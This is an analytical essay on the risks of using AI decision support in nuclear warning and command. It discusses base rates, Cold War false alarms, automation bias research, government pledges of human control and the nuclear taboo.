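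In an acute crisis the base rate is higher. If the chance of real preparations is one in ten and false alarms stay at 1 per cent, an alarm from the same software is right 92 per cent of the time. But false alarms would probably rise in a crisis, because an adversary who fears attack will disperse missiles and put bombers on alert, which are the signs the software is meant to detect. If false alarms rose to 30 per cent of the weeks without real preparations, an alarm would be right only 27 per cent of the time. The system's reliability in a crisis therefore depends on its false-alarm rate in a crisis, which tests in quiet weeks cannot measure.

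### Learning from events that have not happened

No nuclear-armed state has launched a nuclear attack on another in the roughly 4,000 weeks since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. A program meant to predict such an attack therefore has no examples to learn from, and nobody could check a claim that it catches 99 per cent of real cases. The records also cover too few weeks to confirm that it raises a false alarm only once in 40,000 weeks.

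Developers have to train their systems on other data, such as data from conventional wars, exercises or peacetime activity. Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Probasco and colleagues note that programs that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A nuclear crisis would change how military staff behave at least as much as the pandemic changed civilian behavior.

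Simulation can supply the missing data for missiles, because engineers understand the physics and can compare a simulated flight with a real one. Political decisions have no comparable theory or test range, so simulated crises reflect their designers' assumptions about leaders. Real data is also biased, because states hide their rarest and most valuable weapons, and some hide them better than others. A program therefore learns most about the adversaries who are worst at concealment. An adversary can also feed it false signs.

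Probasco and colleagues suggest that, instead of reporting a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, software could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of the cases where analysts had seen particular indicators. The user would then know what the figure is based on and could ask whether the present case is similar. This would help in some fields, but no nuclear power has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so software forecasting such an attack would have no past cases to report.

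### Programmes that move towards forecasting

Companies and officials already advertise AI as a way to get early warning of preparations for war. In September 2026, for example, the Pentagon requested software that could uncover "predictive threat behaviors." Two other lines of work predate that request.

"Left of launch" is military jargon for stopping a missile before it is fired. The term comes from planners' timelines, which run from left to right. The New Republic traces its first public use to a 2014 memorandum between the heads of the American army and navy, who wanted the approach as part of a cheaper missile defence. The methods include cyberattack, sabotage and air or missile strikes on launchers. The magazine credits such methods with making North Korean missile tests fail under President Obama, though outside experts have disagreed about whether sabotage or poor engineering caused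 the failures.

In 2019 the Trump administration's review of missile defence went further and treated attacks on an adversary's missiles as part of defence, alongside using interceptors and hardening targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability and that Russia and China would see it as one. Armed forces have long attacked launchers during wars, as American aircraft did in 1991 after Iraq began firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Her objection is strongest when no war has begun and the attacker is relying on a forecast.

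A left-of-launch strike need not be nuclear, but it could still make the adversary fear that he must fire his missiles or lose them.

The second line of work is a series of exercises by US Northern Command called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. General Glen VanHerck, then head of the command, told reporters in July 2021 that machine learning could give leaders days of warning instead of hours or minutes. He said the software would detect a change from normal activity and alert analysts, who could then point a satellite or another sensor at the location. Used this way, the software does little harm even if most of its alarms are false, because an alarm leads only to another look. VanHerck's claim about days of warning was an official's account of an exercise, with no published error rates.

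The documents and public statements show that the United States wants earlier warning and has plans for strikes before launch, but not that AI forecasts now guide those plans against nuclear powers. The New Republic infers a connection partly from the work of Rhombus Power, a company that reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. That work could support pre-launch strikes, but could equally serve ordinary monitoring.

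Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, has written that the company predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security agencies did. He has an interest in the claim, and those agencies had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. One correct forecast of a conventional war is also little evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms.

### When intelligence reassures

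Better intelligence can also persuade a government that no attack is coming. Rhombus officials told Politico that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their system had shown that activity at Pakistani bases, which others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, was something else. The company is the only source for this claim, but the use is plausible, and it involved interpreting present activity, which is easier than forecasting a decision.

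Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, later told a similar story about the 1983 exercise Able Archer. He said his handlers had asked him during the exercise whether an attack was coming, and he had replied that he saw no sign of one. Historians can confirm only part of his account. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan wrote in his diary a week after the exercise that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied that reports of Soviet fear had changed Reagan's policy.

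The arithmetic supports this use too. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of attack is 50 per cent, and the software catches 99 per cent of real preparations but raises false alarms in 30 per cent of crisis weeks without any. If the software raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1.4 per cent. The software is much better at ruling out an attack than at confirming one. But this result depends on the 99 per cent detection rate, which nobody can verify, and an adversary planning a surprise attack would try hardest to hide its preparations.

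### Maps and forecasts

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* (2026), Leo Keay thinks AI's value lies in mapping the many ways a crisis might unfold, so that leaders can see where escalation tends to run out of control and where they could contain it. He considers whether AI can predict nuclear use the wrong test. Futurists call this kind of mapping foresight, and distinguish it from forecasting, which estimates how likely each outcome is.

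Keay has tried this with large language models. He gives a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He then runs a scenario hundreds of times under different conditions. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. He argues that refusing such tools would also be risky, because nuclear strategy is already based on a handful of crises and some small war games, and people who are too sure of one simple story about how a war will go can cause a catastrophe.

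The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board drew a related conclusion from the failures of 1984. American analysts had offered a single confident judgement that the Soviet fear was not genuine. The Board wanted them to set out a few competing explanations instead, with a rough probability for each and an estimate of the harm if the government wrongly dismissed it. An analyst who saw only a one-in-five chance that the fear was real would still have had to tell the president how dangerous it would be to ignore it. Software that can quickly draft and challenge several explanations might help analysts do this.

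The objection to Keay's proposal is that people may mistake a map for a forecast. Suppose China uses a nuclear weapon in 300 of 500 simulated crises over Taiwan. The 60 per cent reflects how a language model behaves under its designer's assumptions, but it looks like the probability that China would use one in a real crisis. Planners who see the result every month may come to regard Chinese nuclear use as normal, write it into their contingency plans and recommend a higher state of alert. China, unaware of the simulations, would see only the alert and might respond in a way that appeared to confirm them.

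Keay's own essay suggests how easily this happens. He states that his aim is exploration, not prediction, but he also reports that nuclear use is most plausible when a state is losing a regional war and its survival is not at stake, which is a claim about the world. He supports it with simulations, tabletop exercises and his own political and military analysis, which is better than relying on the simulations alone. But if all three draw on the same literature about escalation, they could share its errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. That literature may also overrepresent crises that escalated, since historians write much more about them than about crises that ended quietly.

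The claim that officials will mistake scenarios for forecasts rests mainly on psychology and what is known of bureaucracies, and it has had little direct testing on people who make nuclear policy. A 2024 war game about a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, is some evidence against it, because players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. But they were using an unfamiliar tool in a short exercise. A planning staff that has read the same scenarios every month for years would have less reason to question them.

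## Human judgement: what a person in the loop can correct

Governments usually answer the worry that staff will stop questioning their software by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each important step. This helps only if that person can recognise a mistake and is willing to act on it. Officers did both in the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, and AI could either preserve or remove the conditions in which they did so.

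### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack, and the same warning appeared at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Somebody had loaded a test scenario into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected a launch. That was enough for the officers to judge the warning false, even though they did not know what had caused it. The alert ended in less than ten minutes, but by then fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

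In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. The Pentagon's screens gave different figures, and NORAD's showed no attack. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked with the sensor stations, which had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip had been putting twos in place of zeros in routine messages that normally reported no missiles. The fault recurred three days later, when staff had more reason to suspect a false alarm.

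Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that one such alarm nearly reached the president. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. About a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches. Historians are unsure which of the alarms this was, but the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980.

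The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss. Shortly after midnight, a satellite warning system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. It gave these reports its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radars could not yet have seen missiles at that distance. Operators watching the satellite's picture could not make out a launch, but the light in that area was poor, so they could have missed one.

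Petrov reported the alarm as false. He later explained that he would have expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. He had also worked on the warning system as an engineer, and knew that the authorities had rushed it into service with faults. He admitted that he had been unsure, and put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He knew he was right only when no missiles arrived. Most of this account comes from Petrov himself, years afterwards.

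He did not control any weapons. Some specialists on the Soviet forces doubt that a different report would have led to a launch, because his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation. But if he had reported an attack, he would have passed a false warning to frightened leaders who had little time to check it.

### What the officers needed

In both American cases, independent evidence settled the question. The computers that fed the screens had failed, but the sensors had not, and officers could reach the sensor stations without going through those computers. If a single program had combined all the data and the stations had reported only to that program, the officers would have had nothing to compare the screens with. Officers who use data-fusion software therefore need a separate way to reach the sensor stations, and the stations need trained people who can still read a radar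 plot.

Petrov had almost no independent evidence, so he relied on what he knew about the adversary and the warning system. Invented numbers can illustrate how much he could infer from the small number of missiles reported. Suppose an officer at first thinks a real attack and a technical fault are equally likely. He believes that only one in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but that half of all faults would produce a number that small. A warning of five missiles should then lower his estimate of the probability of a real attack from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

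That reasoning depends on the officer being right about the adversary's plans. Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a small strike aimed at themselves, with the missiles NATO was about to deploy in Europe. An officer with that possibility in mind would have found five missiles much less reassuring.

Petrov's knowledge of the machine may be the hardest of these advantages to keep. He could imagine a satellite mistaking something else for a rocket plume, though he did not guess the actual cause, sunlight reflected from high clouds. An officer using a machine-learning system would find this harder because its mistakes are difficult to foresee.

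But software could have caught at least one of these errors. In June 1980 the same system sent contradictory numbers to different command posts, and a simple program comparing them could have flagged the mismatch within a second. Later changes to the American system made its computers check messages more thoroughly for errors.

An officer also needs to be free to disagree with the computer. Petrov could report his own judgement because his post required one. If the procedure had been to forward the computer's assessment unless he could prove it wrong, he would have had to forward it. Even so, his superiors praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

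### When people are the danger

These cases are a selected sample. No false alarm has led to nuclear war, so every false alarm on record is one that somebody caught or that did no harm. The record would look the same whether the officers had excellent judgement or had been lucky a few times.

It would also look the same if officers disbelieved every alarm. Since no real missile attack has occurred, an officer who always said "false" would have a perfect record. That habit would fail in a real attack, as disbelief did at Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941, two privates at the Opana Point radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the Japanese attack began. They telephoned a lieutenant, who told them not to worry because he knew that American bombers were due from roughly that direction. Much like Petrov 42 years later, he used his knowledge of the situation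 to explain away a strange signal, but in his case the attack was real.

People have also created nuclear danger without help from machines. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, and others talked him out of it. Other veterans have disputed parts of that account.

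If the story is true, one officer nearly ordered the launch, and a second officer prevented it by being on board and having enough standing to object. American procedures give such people many chances to challenge a false alarm before it reaches the president, but once the president has decided, nobody has the authority to overrule him. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, made a similar point when he wondered how much better he should feel that a human being, not a computer, would make the final decision.

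The relevant comparison is between a person using a given tool and the same person without it. Evidence that people make mistakes does not show that software would correct those mistakes, because the software may fail in the same cases or lead them to dismiss a correct suspicion.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can make a person act on a wrong alert, or miss something because no alert came. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft, killing three people. Operators were formally in the loop, but the automated tracking and identification of aircraft had gone wrong, and the crews' established practice favoured the automatic settings. People can also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject a program that performs better than they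 do.

Automation bias can make a human check much less effective. Suppose a program makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, and an officer would detect nine out of ten if he examined each with an open mind. He would let 100 through. If he accepts the program's answer without real thought half the time, he lets through 550, the 500 he never examined and 50 of those he did, even though his formal role hasn't changed.

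In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn reported a survey experiment on when people follow such advice. It involved about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and some or all of the identifying features were hidden.

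In most rounds, participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the text described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch, except in a control condition, where they got no advice and could not switch.

Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. This probably understates how readily they deferred, because advice that agrees with someone's answer gives no reason to change it. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If people switched only when contradicted, they gave way in about 46 per cent of those rounds. This is a rough estimate that Horowitz and Kahn do not report.

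Changing an answer to match the advice was often sensible. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have little reason to trust their first answer over that of a well-tested adviser. Switches were counted the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so the count measures reliance on advice, only some of which is automation bias.

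The experiment's most useful finding is that the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest among people with a moderate background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with an index that combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent at the top. The pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. But background was not randomly assigned, so people with more of it may differ in other ways. There were also few real experts, as only 25 people answered both difficult knowledge questions correctly.

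Other effects were small. Harder pictures raised switching by about 3 percentage points, and describing the adviser as thoroughly tested raised it by less than 2. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered switching after AI advice by about 1 point. People followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still in testing. This result does not support the claim that people generally trust machines more than other people.

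Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public as study participants on the grounds that identifying aircraft is a task for fairly junior personnel, and they see no reason to expect such personnel to behave differently. That is debatable, since a radar operator has months of training and answers to a superior. The results are even harder to apply to a president, who is judging an adversary's intentions and has a lifetime of opinions about them.

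The problem may be worse than the experiment suggests for systems that show their answer straight away. Participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer whose screen already reads "probable launch, 94 per cent" never forms an independent first impression.

Few experiments have given people AI advice during a simulated nuclear crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 game on Taiwan offers some evidence against blind deference, because players slowed down to examine the AI's reasoning, but the game was small. Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on what the models recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), for example, collected about 380,000 answers from eight language models but did not test how a human reader would respond to them. When the models were asked a question about escalation five times,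 all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. An officer who saw a single answer with a neat rationale would not see this instability, though asking a second time would sometimes reveal it.

An experiment closer to the real problem would put serving officers through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice, plant errors in some of the advice, and vary the time available. It would also have to include cases where the simulated attack is real, so that participants could not score well just by rejecting every warning.

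### Shaping a decision without making it

A person can overrule a recommendation only if he knows it has been made, and he is much less able to notice an option the software has left out. In the simple model of the decision, a leader whose first warning puts the chance of attack at 0.85 expects to lose 85 by not striking and 80 by striking, but only about 68 by waiting for a good second sensor and then deciding. If a planning tool lists "strike now" and "do not strike" but omits "wait for the second sensor", striking becomes the best option on the screen, even though the software has recommended nothing and the leader's threshold and estimate of the danger have not changed.

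Such an omission need not be deliberate. A tool designed to match weapons to targets will list ways of hitting targets and leave out telephoning the adversary. Jensen and colleagues gave their models five options, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Because a fixed list could exclude answers the models would otherwise have given, they repeated some questions with "none of the above" added. A leader could ask for that option too, but would first have to suspect that the list is incomplete.

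Human staff have always been able to influence a leader's decision through the options they present. Henry Kissinger joked that officials like to offer a leader three choices: nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. Officials have often included extreme options to make the others look moderate, but this can go wrong. The New York Times reported that in January 2020 military officials gave President Trump a list of options that included killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani as the most extreme choice. They did not expect him to choose it, but he did.

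The order of options can matter too, because people tend to favour what they read first when they are tired or in a hurry. Language models show a similar bias on multiple-choice questions, which is why Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time. If a model ranks the options and a hurried person then favours the top of the list, the two biases add up. For briefing a president, a more practical remedy than shuffling is to have two teams prepare the list separately, then compare what each included, left out and placed first.

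The confidence a program states is a third way it can influence a decision. A figure such as 94 per cent may mean that the program was right in 94 per cent of similar tests, or it may be an internal score that nobody has compared with results. In 1983 Petrov's system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. A figure also loses its qualifications as it is passed up the chain of command. An analyst may know that "94 per cent" assumes all the sensors are working, but the next officer hears only "94 per cent", and the president hears "almost certain".

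SIPRI warns that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a decision-maker towards acting. That is plausible where a screen shows a threat beside a possible response, since inaction then looks like negligence. But an opaque program could equally advise waiting. Opacity mainly stops people from correcting the program's errors, and whether those errors favour acting or waiting depends on how the designers built it and what data they trained it on.

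A leader can therefore sincerely say that he made the decision himself even when software used earlier in the process had settled most of it. Anyone judging official promises of human control should take this into account.

### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves out Israel and North Korea. SIPRI counted "just over half" in 2025. The counts probably differ because they use different standards for how explicit a statement must be.

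In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told ChinaTalk that he proposed this in mid-2021 and that people at the Defense Department wondered why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions in the first place. The promise appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation, and McGuire thinks officials let it through partly because they had bigger disputes to settle.

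The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis that reaches the president. France and the United Kingdom have made a similar promise, which also covers actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions. But none of the three has explained publicly which actions are critical or what the human must do, so an officer who only reads an AI-written summary and forwards it can count as being in the loop.

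Congress used narrower language in a defence law of December 2024. The law's policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards refers to human action in carrying out the president's decisions, but not in informing them.

The agreement with China is narrower still. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears as academic and wanted to discuss export controls. In Peru that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newspaper describes this as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement covers only the decision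 to use nuclear weapons, so both governments could run their warning systems on AI without breaking it. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, would not call it an agreement, but he considers it a success that the same sentence appeared in both sides' accounts of the meeting.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is the broadest text so far. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It named dangers such as shorter response times, automation bias and "induced distortions in decision-making environments". It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will keep control.

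Such resolutions are not binding, and the states that own the weapons did not support this one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, on 1 December 2025. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

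The United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection, apparently to that companion text, that it could lead to "a global governance regime". The association thinks the same outlook explains the American vote on nuclear command. That outlook explains the British and French votes less well, because neither country opposed the companion resolution. Both had already promised human control over what informs their decisions, so they were presumably objecting to something else in the nuclear text.

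Other nuclear diplomacy in 2026 produced no binding rule on AI. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without the consensus needed for a final document, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In December, 75 states at a conference on the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain entirely under human control, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

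The United States and China have resumed talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they still had to decide what counts as one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for using the channel might be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would do little about a biased assessment that officers had accepted as normal, because nobody would recognise it as an incident.

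In a speech in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

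The agreement between the US and Chinese leaders goes beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement includes the agreement. The Chinese version is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

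Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration the same day. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ta Nea's *Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν μπορεί να κερδηθεί* (2026) lists the declaration's four points, none of which concerns AI.

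| Commitment | Who made it | What people are to control | Does it reach the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, but without saying how |
| Similar statement | France, United Kingdom | Actions critical to informing and executing national decisions | Yes, but without saying how |
| Affirmation in Peru, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
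| Defence law, December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decision | Not explicitly |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | UN General Assembly, with no nuclear-weapon state in favour | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | Yes, but not binding |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | The launch of major military operations | Not clearly, and not in writing |

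The United States and China have both promised in writing to reserve for humans only the order to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues describe statements by Russia, India and Pakistan that also concern decisions to use the weapons. The order is the easiest part to reserve for a person, because no leader wants to give up that power. The promises therefore rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, which few governments were planning, and mostly place few limits on AI decision support.

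### What covering the analysis would require

A promise that covered the analysis would aim to ensure that a person could still catch the kind of error that officers caught in 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would not have to ban AI from nuclear command, and McGuire calls the idea of such a ban "profoundly wrong".

A government would first have to specify which products it means. Warning assessments, estimates of an adversary's intentions, lists of options, forecasts of casualties and the war plans that staff prepare in peacetime all inform a president. For each, the government could name an officer who is responsible for the content and has access to the underlying material. That access means a direct line to each sensor station for missile warning, bypassing the program that combines the stations' data, and a record of the options the software discarded when it produced a list.

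Officers could also write down their own estimate before they see the program's, as the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did. The added time matters little when a crisis lasts for days. Under missile attack, however, flight time limits how long there is to decide, and even half a minute is a significant loss, so a government might reasonably reserve the procedure for slower decisions.

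The armed forces could test whether the human check works by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones in exercises and counting how many of the wrong ones the staff accept. If the staff caught all of 30 planted errors, the armed forces could be about 95 per cent confident that the staff miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. The exercises would also have to include simulated real attacks, because otherwise a staff that rejected every recommendation would pass.

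Commanders in a war would be tempted to drop these checks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on the machine's recommendations under pressure. Drills of this sort would also supply some concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which Liao said are still lacking.

Other governments would find such a promise difficult to verify. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it cannot show whether an officer reads the radar data himself or just accepts the software's assessment. States could describe their procedures to one another, or invite observers to an exercise that uses invented data, without revealing the software. Rivals would still have to trust that officers follow the same procedures in routine operations.

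## The norm against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

An officer who misses a mistake in the software's advice may still refuse to recommend a nuclear strike because he thinks it would be morally wrong, and the president may refuse to order one for the same reason. The critics' fourth premise is that reliance on AI will weaken this reluctance. How much that matters depends on how much the reluctance has restrained leaders so far, which scholars dispute.

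### Three explanations for restraint

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes this partly to a nuclear taboo, which she defines as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". She uses "taboo" to mean the belief that first use is wrong, so eighty years of non-use would not amount to a taboo if governments had held back only because they never needed the weapons.

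She calls it a taboo because people expect terrible and unpredictable consequences from breaking it, and because it is a "bright line" that rules out using even the smallest nuclear weapon. It is an odd taboo in that the nuclear powers may own the forbidden weapons and openly prepare to use them.

Deterrence theorists attribute the same record to fear of retaliation. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up out of prudence because they worry about their country's reputation and about setting a precedent that others might follow.

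| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | When he would stop holding back | What private records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | He fears nuclear retaliation | When the adversary and its allies cannot retaliate | Estimates of the adversary's response |
| Tradition of non-use | He fears for his country's reputation, or fears a precedent | When the gain seems worth the cost | Estimates of how allies, voters and rivals would react |
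| Taboo | He believes it is wrong | Rarely, even for a large military gain | Statements that it is wrong, or silence because nobody raises it |

In most crises, all three explanations predict that nobody launches, so the useful evidence comes from wars against adversaries that could not retaliate and from what leaders said in private. Tannenwald (1999) searched American records for both in *The Nuclear Taboo*. Records in which officials never discuss using nuclear weapons are the hardest to interpret, because the officials may simply have had no use for them.

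### Wars in which retaliation was unlikely

When the Korean War began in 1950, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but could barely threaten the United States with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical reasons for not using the bomb. They had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an unimpressive result would weaken deterrence elsewhere. Diplomats worried about opinion abroad. One State Department official warned that the bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would harm the United States even if it did no more damage than conventional bombs. President Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

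The best evidence that a taboo existed comes from private discussions in President Eisenhower's National Security Council, which considered using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times in the spring of 1953. Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". They had less reason to exaggerate in a private meeting than in public, and they would not have wanted to destroy a constraint they did not think existed. Neither man shared the taboo, but both expected other people to penalize them politically for breaking it. In May the council approved a contingency plan for an atomic attack on China. China accepted terms for a truce a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have stopped the attack.

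In Vietnam, small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did have a prudential reason, fear of a wider war with China, but many also refused to discuss nuclear use. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, told State Department planners about hypothetical devices that would use a nuclear explosion to hurl metal projectiles, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners unanimously opposed the idea, even when the explosion would take place in the United States. Concern for the victims cannot explain that reaction, but worry about precedent might, because any nuclear explosion in a war would blur the line between nuclear and conventional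 weapons.

Richard Nixon's case fits none of the three explanations neatly. In 1969 his staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, along with a secret study of nuclear strikes on its rail links to China. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge protests against the war that October. Tannenwald concludes that he probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons but was held back because other people did. His motive was prudence, but other people's revulsion at nuclear weapons gave him more reason to be prudent, so a taboo can restrain even a leader who does not share it.

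The 1991 Gulf War is a weaker test of the taboo because the coalition could win without nuclear or chemical weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a strike on its troops in the desert would have killed few civilians, yet President George H. W. Bush decided in advance that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Tannenwald replies that American forces had good conventional alternatives partly because of the stigma on nuclear weapons. That may be true, but if the lack of need for the weapons is also treated as evidence for the taboo, the case can hardly count against it.

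Tannenwald claims only that the record of nuclear non-use cannot be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. Her evidence supports this claim for the United States, but she did not examine whether leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad felt the same constraint. Some of her American witnesses also had reasons to present their motives favourably. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had played no part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons and that he and his colleagues had simply thought nuclear use was wrong, an account Tannenwald finds implausible.

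### Whether the public shares the taboo

Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that if people hold a real taboo, their support for breaking it should not depend much on what they would gain. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a survey experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the polling firm YouGov assembled five groups of about 150 Americans. In one experiment, participants read an invented news story about terrorists keeping stolen Russian nuclear weapons at a base in Syria, which the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. Some participants read that either attack had a 90 per cent chance of success, while others read that the conventional attack was less likely to work.

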